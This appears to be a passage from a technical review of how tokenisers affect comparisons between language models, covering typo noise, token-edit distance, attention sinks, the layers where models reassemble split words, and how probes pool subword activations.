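An edit to one character can change more than the token that contained it, because the tokeniser segments the altered word again. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but the misspelling "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly". The model receives an unrelated word and a rare fragment instead of a common token. Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenisers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such errors.

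*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measures this disruption with a token-edit distance, which is the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the corrupted one, divided by the number of clean tokens. At a 10% rate, each character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokeniser, while each deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The distances under character noise were 0.71 for GPT-2, 0.66 for Qwen2.5 and 0.69 for Llama. Random character edits to English text therefore disrupt about the same proportion of the token sequence in all three, although the resulting fragments differ.

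The number of changed tokens doesn't fully determine the effect on the model. Tao and colleagues found that, at equal token-edit distance, word edits moved a model's representation of a sentence about three times as far as character edits. Some models also perform almost as well with unusual segmentation if the text is intact. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), segmenting Chinese text character by character lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance by only about 3% on each of two tasks.

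A typo changes both the spelling and the segmentation, so a researcher needs a second condition to separate their effects. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares typos with re-segmentation, which divides the same visible text into different tokens. If a model handles "assembly" split into two tokens but fails on "asssembly", the number of tokens is probably not the main problem.

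Editing tokens directly can produce a sequence that the tokeniser would never create. In the five-word vocabulary used earlier, "pug" consists of "p" and "ug". Replacing "p" with "h" gives "h" and "ug", but the tokeniser would encode the resulting text, "hug", as one token. Decoding and retokenising the edited sequence would therefore reduce the count from two to one. Passing the token IDs straight to the model preserves the count, but the segmentation may have been very rare in the model's training data.

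### Random tokens from different vocabularies

Chan and colleagues drew each replacement token uniformly from the model's own vocabulary, a common choice that gives each model a different kind of noise. Google designed Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 entries for many languages (*Gemma 2*, 2024), so a random draw from it is more likely than one from GPT-2's to put a piece of Hindi or Korean into an English sentence. Chan and colleagues also replaced words with "alphabetic vocabulary tokens". If these came from each model's own vocabulary, the two model families received different corrupted text.

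A larger vocabulary also makes random tokens harder to predict. Chan and colleagues measured loss as the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave each token. No model can predict a token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so its expected loss on that token is at least $\ln V$. This minimum is 10.8 for GPT-2, which has 50,257 entries, and 11.9 for Qwen2.5, which has 151,665. The minimum expected loss on each random replacement is therefore 1.1 higher for Qwen2.5, however robust the model is.

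A program that replaces tokens by picking random rows of the embedding table can also select rows that correspond to no token. *LangMAP* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-0.5B's table has 271 such rows out of 151,936. With 30% replacement in sequences of 128 tokens, this error would affect about one sequence in fifteen.

### Six perturbations in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Chan and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on 300 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured loss and output divergence, which is the edit distance between a model's continuations of clean and corrupted input, divided by the length of the longer continuation. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on clean text and the following results on corrupted text.

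| Perturbation | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

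At a 5% perturbation rate, character edits seem far more harmful than word replacements, but they also affect several times as many words. As the rate of random-character edits rises from 30% to 50%, loss falls while divergence continues to rise, reaching 0.93. Loss probably falls because heavy corruption breaks the text into very short tokens, so the model only has to guess among a few dozen characters, whereas a random token could be any of 50,257.

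Chan and colleagues compared the families by averaging the loss over the models in each. GPT-2's average was 0.592 higher than Qwen2.5's on clean text and 0.438 higher after 5% of tokens were replaced, so the replacement raised GPT-2's loss by 0.154 less. The next table gives the gap under each perturbation minus the gap on clean text. A negative number means that GPT-2's loss rose by less than Qwen2.5's.

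| Perturbation | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.052 | −0.695 | −0.962 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.096 | −0.519 | −0.822 |
| Random tokens | −0.154 | −0.860 | −1.302 |
| Random words | −0.053 | −0.135 | −0.236 |
| Synonyms | −0.020 | −0.042 | −0.070 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.108 | 0.299 | 0.263 |

These numbers do not establish that GPT-2 is more robust. Even after subtracting the clean loss, the two families' losses are on different scales, because each is an average per token and the tokens differ. For random tokens, Qwen2.5's higher minimum loss would by itself produce gaps of about −0.06, −0.33 and −0.55, roughly two-fifths of those in the table. Shuffling introduces no new tokens, and its gap has the opposite sign. But the vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, because random characters also produce a large negative gap at high rates.

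The averages also mix models of different sizes. With 5% of tokens replaced at random, loss was 4.81 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4.29 in the largest, a bigger difference than the 0.438 gap between the families. Chan and colleagues give no uncertainty for the adjusted gaps. The families' output divergence differed by at most 0.012 under token replacement.

In the smallest GPT-2, CKA between clean and corrupted activations was lowest for character edits and typos and stayed relatively high for shuffling. Character edits shift token positions and shuffling does not, which may explain part of this ordering. Because of these shifts and the models' different numbers of layers, Chan and colleagues could not use CKA between families. They instead compared intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the activations vary in, calculated from each activation's distance to its two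 nearest neighbours. This method does not require matching positions, but each token contributes one point, so the tokeniser still determines which points enter the estimate. Token and word replacement changed the intrinsic dimension more in GPT-2 than in Qwen2.5, although GPT-2's loss rose by less.

Chan and colleagues patched activations only in the smallest GPT-2. After replacing or shuffling tokens, they restored the clean output of one attention head at a time (each attention layer has several heads working in parallel). The loss recovered most when they restored heads that tend to promote the token they attend to. The rank correlation between this copying tendency and the recovery of loss was 0.74 for token replacement and 0.60 for shuffling. Tokeniser differences cannot explain this result, because it comes from a single model. It may not extend to typos, which they could not test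 in this way because typos can change the token count.

One of their comparisons transfers better between families. They chose some replacement tokens to increase the loss, then put random tokens in the same positions as a control. The chosen tokens raised the loss more in all six models. At 30% replacement, the loss was 11.03 against 8.52 in the smallest GPT-2, and 10.09 against 8.87 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Within each model, both conditions use the same segmentation and positions, so the direction of the effect is comparable between families, but its size is not because the loss is still measured per token.

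### Attention to misspelt words in four models

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* alters a fixed share of words, either by replacing one letter in each word with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. It then calculates a diversion ratio, the share of attention that goes to corrupted tokens, averaged over all attention layers.

| Model | Vocabulary | Wrong key, 5% of words | Wrong key, 20% | Swap, 5% | Swap, 20% |
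|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 0.046 | 0.118 | 0.061 | 0.148 |
| Mistral 7B | 33,000 | 0.058 | 0.146 | 0.075 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 256,000 | 0.090 | 0.215 | 0.118 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 248,000 | 0.146 | 0.367 | 0.190 | 0.451 |

The study lists Qwen3.5's vocabulary as 152,000, but Qwen's model card gives 248,320, including padding. By the model card's figure, the vocabulary is almost as large as Gemma 2's, yet Qwen3.5's diversion ratio is 60% to 70% higher. This is further evidence that vocabulary size does not predict the ranking.

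The ranking by diversion ratio also does not predict which model loses the most accuracy. When 10% of words contained a wrong-key typo, Llama lost an average of 14.6 percentage points across four reasoning benchmarks and Qwen3.5 lost 13.7, although Qwen3.5's diversion ratio was three times as high as Llama's.

The study does give evidence that fragmentation causes errors within models. Among 4,160 questions that the models answered correctly on clean text, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer after corruption by 1.93. But the kind of fragment also affects accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B answered 95% of a sample of maths problems correctly on clean text. Letter swaps introduced new tokens equal to 4.8% of the original count and reduced accuracy to 79%. Errors like those made by text-recognition software introduced three times as many new tokens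 as the swaps did, but accuracy was still 93%. The study attributes this to those fragments following more familiar patterns.

Attention to the fragments can also be useful. When the experimenters put clean attention patterns into a run on corrupted maths problems, accuracy fell further in three of the four models, by more than chance would explain. Restoring both the clean attention patterns and the clean token embeddings recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. A high diversion ratio may therefore partly reflect processing that uses the fragments to recover the intended word.

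### Do tokenisers explain the differences between models?

Tao and colleagues argue that tokeniser differences contribute to differences in models' robustness, at least to character noise. Their best evidence comes from nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. Scores relative to clean text varied little between models when words were missing (a standard deviation of 2.2% of the mean, averaged over noise levels) and much more under character noise (14.2%). Corrupting characters in blocks of twelve, at the same overall rate, halved the token-edit distance and reduced the spread to 5.6%. The spread was also smaller within groups that share a tokeniser, but this is weaker evidence because models in the same group also share an architecture.

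The case for a tokeniser effect is much weaker for generative models. Tao and colleagues measured how far 10% character noise moved the next-token probabilities of eighteen models, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Nine are Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 models, which have nearly identical tokenisers, yet their scores run from 0.253 to 0.363, most of the full range of 0.241 to 0.363. The standard deviation is 0.042 among these nine and 0.031 among the other nine, which come from several families with different tokenisers. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B have the same tokeniser and size but scored 0.266 and 0.318. Something other than the tokeniser must account for most of this variation.

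Fragmentation could explain the diversion ranking only if it differed greatly between models. Qwen3.5's diversion ratio is 3.0 to 3.2 times Llama's for both kinds of typo at every severity. If a corrupted token attracted equal attention in both models, corrupted tokens would have to make up about three times as large a share of Qwen3.5's input as of Llama's. A threefold difference seems unlikely, because Tao and colleagues' token-edit distances for Qwen2.5 and Llama differ by less than 5%. These distances don't rule it out, since Qwen3.5 has a newer tokeniser, and *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* gives no separate fragmentation figure for Qwen3.5.

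Differences in attention sinks could produce the same ranking. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention whatever it means. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a strong sink leaves less for every other token, including misspelt ones. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that 98.9% of heads in the chat version of Llama 3 8B give more than 30% of their attention to the first token, compared with 88.3% in the chat version of Mistral. *House of Cards* (2024) found no sink in the early layers of Gemma 2, which attended mainly to nearby tokens. Qwen3.5 uses gated attention, which lets a head reduce its own output, and *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such gates eliminate sinks. The order from strongest sink to weakest would be Llama, Mistral,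 Gemma and Qwen, the reverse of the diversion ranking.

The size of the effect is also plausible. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give over 80% of their attention to the first token. Combined with Gu and colleagues' figure for Llama 3, this implies that the first token receives at least 53% of attention, leaving at most 47% for the rest. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) describe a separate model in which gating reduced the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8%. If Qwen3.5 resembles that model, it has at least twice as much attention left for other tokens as Llama does. A first-token share of about 69% in Llama would account for the whole threefold difference.

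There are several reasons for caution. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in models of about one million parameters. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) still found intermittent sinks in Qwen3.6-27B, which has a similar mixed design. Gemma 2's place in the order may depend on its start token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-2-9B develops the very large activations that usually accompany sinks only when the input includes that token. The example in *House of Cards*, however, begins with an ordinary word. Only 8 of Qwen3.5's 32 layers use standard attention weights, so its diversion ratio is an average over a different kind of model.

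A researcher could test the two explanations by measuring both quantities on the same prompts. They would add up the attention to all the tokens of each misspelt word, leaving out attention to the first token of the prompt, and compare the total with the attention the same word received when spelt correctly. If the ranking disappeared, sinks would be the better explanation. If it remained and matched how heavily each tokeniser fragments the misspelt words, the tokeniser would be the better explanation.

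*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) provides a way to compare attention on clean text. It assigns each token's attention score to all the characters the token covers, so that profiles from different tokenisers have the same units. Across 67 models, a model's profile had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others. Models with different tokenisers therefore attend to largely the same parts of a text. A rank correlation would not show, however, whether one model gives misspelt words three times as much total attention as another.

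### Choosing a unit and reporting exposure

The right unit depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to perturb | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| One released model copes better with typos than another | characters | give both models the same misspelt text and do not equalise the number of changed tokens |
| One family is more sensitive to missing or wrong words | whole words | take replacements from one list, not from each model's vocabulary |
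| Larger models in one family are more robust | tokens, if the models share a tokeniser | use the same positions and replacement tokens in every model |
| A particular component restores a prediction | tokens | keep the token count fixed and compare conditions within each model |
| Segmentation itself affects a model | the segmentation of unchanged text | check that the tokens still decode to the same text |

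Whole-word replacements are the best starting point for comparing robustness between model families, especially if both tokenisers encode the old and new words as single tokens. But choosing a good unit is not enough to show that architecture or training data makes one family more robust, because the models will still have learned from different tokens.

A researcher cannot equalise every kind of exposure at once. Solving the exposure formula for the replacement rate gives $p = 1-(1-E)^{1/k}$, where $E$ is the share of words affected and $k$ is the number of tokens per word. To affect 30% of words that have two tokens each, a researcher would replace 16% of tokens. For a second model that keeps those words whole, the rate would be 30%. The same share of words would be affected in both models, but the second would lose almost twice as much text.

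For each model and perturbation rate, a paper should therefore report:

- the share of characters edited or overwritten
- the share of words affected
- the token-edit distance per clean token
- the ratio of corrupted to clean token counts
- the share of unchanged tokens that moved to a new position

A paper that uses token replacement should also state which vocabulary supplied the replacements and whether the researcher excluded special markers and unused rows. A researcher can check all of this before running any model, using only the tokenisers and the two versions of the text. If one model's activations change twice as much as another's and its token-edit distance is also twice as large, the comparison has not yet shown that the models process the same disruption differently.

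## How models combine word fragments, and in which layers

GPT-2 has to combine " em" and "powers" before later layers can use the word "empowers", whereas a model with " empowers" in its vocabulary has a vector for the whole word before its first layer. If a researcher compares the two models at layer 3, GPT-2 may still be combining the fragments while the other model is already relating the word to the rest of the sentence. Researchers call this combining process detokenisation, and it finishes at the position of the word's last fragment.

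### Early evidence from Llama 2

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied detokenisation mainly in Llama 2 7B. They split words that are normally one token into fragments, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they found the token embedding closest to the activation at the last fragment. It matched the original word for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. When typos caused the split, only 66% matched in any layer.

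Words that the tokeniser itself splits have no row of their own. For these, Kaplan and colleagues asked the model to repeat a word and inserted the last fragment's activation into the prompt. Activations from layers 5 to 7 produced the right word in 64% of cases, but for 22.6% of words no layer's activation did. The two tests therefore peak eight to ten layers apart in the same model. The tests used different words, but the gap is still a reason not to compare one model's depth on one test with another model's depth on a different test.

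Kaplan and colleagues also found that the last fragment attends strongly to earlier fragments in layers 1 and 2 and much less in later layers. Feed-forward networks then add vectors that resemble the whole word. Deleting those additions reduced the share of recovered words from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen additions had almost no effect. Llama 3 8B showed similar trends across layers in the recovery tests.

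In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single activation. At the last token of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Other positions showed no such fall. Feucht and colleagues think a representation of the whole word or name replaces the information about its parts.

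They then used this erasure to search for the units each model forms. On the same 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they found in Llama 2 were split words or names, compared with 5% in Llama 3, where the sequences included longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Llama 3 has fewer words to assemble because its vocabulary is larger. But the method missed at least 98% of split words in both models, so its results are weak evidence about which units the models use.

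### Canonicity and the two splits of "advanced"

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how well each split succeeds. They also started from words that the tokeniser keeps whole, 8,933 of them for Llama 2 7B. They ran the model once on the whole word and once on an artificial split, and compared the two activations late in the network. They call the resulting score canonicity:

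$$\text{canonicity}=\cos\left(h^{(n-2)}_{\text{last fragment}},\;h^{(n-2)}_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $n$ is the number of layers, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so $n-2$ is the second-to-last layer. They avoid the last layer because it reshapes activations to predict the next token.

Canonicity is a good predictor of whether the model's most likely next token will be the same after a split word as after the whole word. The two matched 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity scores, but only 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

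Busigin and Pinter's main example is "advanced". After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicts nearly the same continuations as after the whole word, including "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Both splits have two tokens, and the one that fails is the one that follows the word's grammatical structure. They give more examples, drawn from the words with the largest gaps between their best and worst splits.

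| Word | Best split (canonicity) | Worst split (canonicity) | Top predictions after the worst split |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh · own (0.96) | show · n (0.29) | ights, roll, eth |
| median | med · ian (0.92) | media · n (0.26) | ation, in, ama |
| cried | c · ried (0.92) | cr · ied (0.29) | ie, it, e |

### What attention and the feed-forward network contribute

To separate the two components, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a fragment. They took one component's output at the last fragment in the successful run and patched it into the failed run. They measured how far this moved the failed run towards the successful word, where 100% means it matched that word as closely as the successful run did.

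Some pairs share the last fragment, such as "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). The embedding at the last position is the same in both, so any difference must come from attention. Patching the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component, and patching earlier components had no effect.

Other pairs share the first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). In these pairs, attention carries almost the same information from the first fragment in both runs, and patching its output closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of layer 1's feed-forward network (MLP) closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the first fragment to the last position, where the feed-forward network combines it with the last fragment.

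Attention also moves information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The patch also raised how often the failed run predicted the same next token as the successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. A patch from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9%.

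Words split into more fragments take more layers to combine. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole activation at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2, that was layer 2 for words in two fragments, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The middle fragments pass information along, and several can do so in parallel, which may be why going from three fragments to six adds only one layer.

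### Depth in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers varied widely. The table gives the first layer that reached the 80% threshold in ten of the models.

| Model | Position encoding | Tokeniser | Layers in model | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
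| GPT-2 Large | learned | GPT-2 | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | GPT-2 | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | GPT-2 | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | GPT-2 | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | GPT-2 | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | Llama 2 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | Gemma 2 | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | GPT-NeoX | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
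| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | GPT-NeoX | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | BLOOM | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The layers in which a model combines word fragments vary with how it represents position. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each absolute position, which it adds to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Busigin and Pinter report a range of 1 to 5 layers for combining fragments in rotary models and 5 to 10 in models with learned positions. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and its results fall between the two groups. Model size, width, training data and tokeniser do not divide the models in this way.

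Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with rotary position encoding can pick out the preceding token immediately, while a model with learned positions must first work out which token is adjacent. They have not tested this explanation, and they did not change the position encoding while keeping the rest of a model fixed.

### Why GPT-2's slower assembly can look like a tokeniser effect

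GPT-2 differs from Llama, Gemma and Qwen in both its tokeniser and its position encoding. If a researcher finds that GPT-2 processes split words several layers later than Gemma 2, the cause could be GPT-2's smaller vocabulary or its position encoding. The two explanations are hard to separate in Busigin and Pinter's sample, because all five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokeniser.

GPT-J is the only model in the study that separates the effect of the tokeniser from that of position encoding. It uses GPT-2's tokeniser with rotary encoding and reaches the threshold at layer 1, earlier than any other model in the study. GPT-Neo has the same tokeniser and was also trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, but it uses learned positions and does not reach the threshold until layer 5. GPT-Neo is much smaller than GPT-J, but OPT 6.7B is about GPT-J's size, also combines GPT-2's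 tokeniser with learned positions, and does not reach the threshold until layer 10. GPT-2's tokeniser therefore does not by itself make assembly slow. However, this argument relies heavily on GPT-J, and no model in the study combines learned positions with a different tokeniser.

The tokeniser still determines how many words need assembling. Suppose a probe can read some property at layer 2 in whole words and two layers after assembly in split words. For words in two fragments, that means layer 9 in GPT-2 XL and layer 4 in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 XL's tokeniser splits 23% of English words and Gemma's splits 11%. If we count every split word as two fragments, the property becomes readable at layer 3.6 on average in GPT-2 XL and layer 2.2 in Gemma. The averages differ by 1.4 layers even though the two models handle whole words identically.

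How much of that gap is due to the tokenisers depends on which model the researcher adjusts. If Gemma split as many words as GPT-2, the gap would shrink by about 0.2 layers, but if GPT-2 split as few as Gemma, it would shrink by about 0.8. The results differ because the effect of splitting is the number of split words multiplied by the delay for each one, and that delay differs between the models. Testing only words that both tokenisers keep whole would remove the gap in this example.

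If GPT-2 appears to represent grammar in later layers than Gemma, a delay caused by position encoding could explain the difference, even if the two models learned grammar in the same way. If the claim is about architecture, that delay may be part of the finding.

### Evidence on Qwen and Llama 3

Busigin and Pinter did not test Qwen or Llama 3, and the available evidence on these models comes from other measures. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied a version of Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, mainly to Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that fragments often merged in steps. For example, the tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could reproduce "Lay" from the activation at "ay" in the first layer, and the whole name from the activation at "la" in the fifth. These layers come from a single example and are not directly comparable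 with the depths in the table.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave three models questions split into single characters and checked which of the text's normal tokens they could decode from each layer's activations. The table shows the highest share of these tokens recovered in any layer on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how much splitting the text changed accuracy.

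| Model | Highest share of tokens recovered | When recovery happens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | mostly in early layers | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | gradually | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | about a quarter early, most of the rest in middle to late layers | −35.8 |

All three models use rotary encoding, so it alone does not determine in which layers a model combines fragments into words. Model size probably matters too. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 24.5 points and the 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.3, and the larger model showed stronger recovery in early layers. The Llama model was the smallest of the three in the table, so its late recovery may not be typical of Llama 3.

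Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest recovery score but lost the least accuracy. It may process some fragments without forming anything close to the normal token's embedding, in which case the decoding method would miss them. Qwen's score also depended on token length. It recovered 86% of two-character tokens but 39% of those with five or more characters, while Gemma recovered just over 80% of both. A model whose tokeniser has longer tokens could therefore score lower because its tokens are harder to recover.

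Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, also found differences between these families. They took 3,432 English words that six models all store as single tokens, split each into two fragments and ran the fragments through each model separately. They then added the two vectors, learned a rotation that maps these sums onto whole-word vectors, and tested whether the rotated sum matched the right word. The method worked well at most depths in Gemma 2 and moderately well in Qwen2.5 until the later layers. In Llama 3 it worked only at the embedding layer, and only to a limited extent. When they ran both fragments through Llama 3 together, it also worked in the middle layers.

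Every model was tested on the same whole words, but the fragments could differ because each fragment had to be in that model's vocabulary, so the three patterns may partly reflect the tokenisers. Peng and colleagues measured how closely simple addition matches a whole word, so their results do not give the layer at which a model finishes assembling the word.

### Do models recover the word anyway?

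Detokenisation might remove the tokeniser's influence after a few layers. There is some causal evidence that models rely on the words they recover. When Yang and colleagues removed the component of the activations that pointed towards the recovered tokens, accuracy fell substantially if they started in the early layers and hardly changed if they started late. In one example, they stopped the letters of "France" from attending to one another in a question about the country's capital, and the probability of "Paris" fell from over 0.99 to 0.18, with most of the remaining probability going to other cities.

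But recovery often fails, as the low-canonicity splits show. These failures do not give a failure rate for ordinary text, because Busigin and Pinter chose splits that the tokeniser would not normally produce. Naturally split words are usually rarer, but the model has seen their fragments together in training. Low canonicity may also overstate the problem, because a model could represent a word usefully without matching its whole-token activation. Similarly, the model may have recovered some of the 22.6% of naturally split words that failed Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, because the test also requires it to spell the word out again.

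Researchers can use Chinese characters to test whether the fragments still affect meaning. Most characters contain a component called a semantic radical, which often hints at the meaning. Unicode arranges characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same bytes, and a byte-level tokeniser often gives them the same first token. The match between radicals and first tokens is imperfect. In Llama 3, the characters for "camel" (骆) and "skeleton" (骷) share a first token, although the first contains the radical for "horse" and the second the radical for "bone".

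Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, used such mismatches to test GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When asked whether two characters had the same radical, all three models were more likely to answer yes if the characters shared a first token. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered yes more often when the characters shared only the token than when they shared only the radical. Shared tokens also raised ratings of similarity in meaning by 0.26 to 0.74 points on a five-point scale, after Haslett controlled for shared radicals and for how similarly people use the characters in text.

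The effect also appears in European languages. Haslett asked the models, in twelve European languages, which of five words was unlike the others. In one English set, all five words had the suffix "ing", but GPT-4's tokeniser ends four of them with the token "ing" and the fifth, "whimpering", with "pering". Across such sets, GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the word with the different final token 34% of the time and Llama 3 chose it 26% of the time, where chance is 20%.

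The sizes of the Chinese effects cannot be compared between models, because each model's tokeniser determined which characters Haslett could use. GPT-4 splits 89% of the characters in the database and GPT-4o splits 57%, so the GPT-4o test contained rarer characters. Haslett thinks this explains why shared tokens seemed to matter more in GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Haslett showed the models characters and words in isolation and recorded only their answers. Haslett notes two possible explanations for the results. The models may still use the fragments while processing a character, or training may have made characters with shared tokens more alike in their final representations. If training is the cause, reading a later layer would not remove the effect, even with complete detokenisation.

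### Comparing layers by number or by relative depth

Comparing two model families at the same layer number is unreliable when either model receives split words. Busigin and Pinter found that patching the last fragment closed 60.5% of the gap by the end of layer 1 in Llama 2 7B, but only 2.3% in GPT-2 XL. At that layer, Llama has mostly combined the fragments into a word, while GPT-2 has barely begun to.

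Researchers often compare relative depth instead, for example by matching the layer a quarter of the way through each model. This doesn't solve the problem, because the number of layers needed for assembly does not grow with model size. Pythia 1B and Pythia 6.9B share a tokeniser and reach the threshold at the same layers, but Pythia 1B has 16 layers and Pythia 6.9B has 32. For words in two fragments, the threshold layer is therefore 25% of the way through the small model and 12.5% through the large one. Matching by layer number works better for these two models, but the GPT-2 and Llama 2 results show that this doesn't hold across model families.

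Averaging across models can hide the mismatch. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes for a word's identity and its inflection, such as tense, at every layer of several models. Its main English results average GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B together as small models. A gradual rise in that average could come from a gradual process in every model, or from models that finish assembling split words at different depths. The study's separate curves for each model are better suited to questions about which layers do this.

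A better approach is to plot the full curve for each model, with separate lines for words of one, two, three and more tokens. If GPT-2 lags behind Gemma only on split words, slower assembly is a likely explanation. If it lags equally on whole words, assembling the target word cannot explain the difference, although split words earlier in the sentence might still contribute. A researcher can also split words artificially to find the layer by which each model has assembled them, and compare only the layers after that. For words of up to four fragments, the comparison would start after layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, which leaves 30 of its 48 layers, and after layer 5 in Gemma 2 2B, which leaves 20 of 26.

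These cut-offs come from words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole. Names, technical terms and other words that it always splits may take longer to form a single representation, or may never form one, so anyone who includes them in a comparison should also check whether the result holds without them.

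## Which token's activation to read, and how to average

A probe needs one vector for each item it labels, but a split word has several activations at each layer and a passage can have hundreds. The researcher has to pick one or combine them, which is called pooling.

The table gives four common rules for a word with $k$ fragments and activations $h_1,\dots,h_k$. The last column applies to models that can't attend to later tokens, such as GPT-2, Qwen, Llama or Gemma.

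| Rule | Vector | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| First fragment | $h_1$ | the earlier text and the first fragment, but nothing from the rest of the word |
| Last fragment | $h_k$ | the earlier text and the whole word |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j h_j$ | the whole word, but $h_k$ has only $1/k$ of the weight |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_j a_j h_j$ | any mixture, including almost pure $h_k$ |

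In the last rule, the weights $a_j$ add up to one. The probe learns them from the labels, and they are separate from the model's own attention weights. All four rules give the same vector when $k=1$, so the choice of rule affects only split words.

### How much the choice matters

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine pooling rules in mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual models with twelve layers each. They trained probes in nine languages to predict grammatical features, parts of speech and the names of people and places. At layer 6 of mBERT, a probe for the case of Finnish nouns was 33.0% accurate when it read the first fragment and 90.7% accurate when it read the last. Finnish marks case with an ending, which is usually in the last fragment. The choice of rule mattered less for parts of speech and little for names. In the grammatical tasks,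 probes that learned how to weight the fragments gave the last one the largest weight for more than 80% of words.

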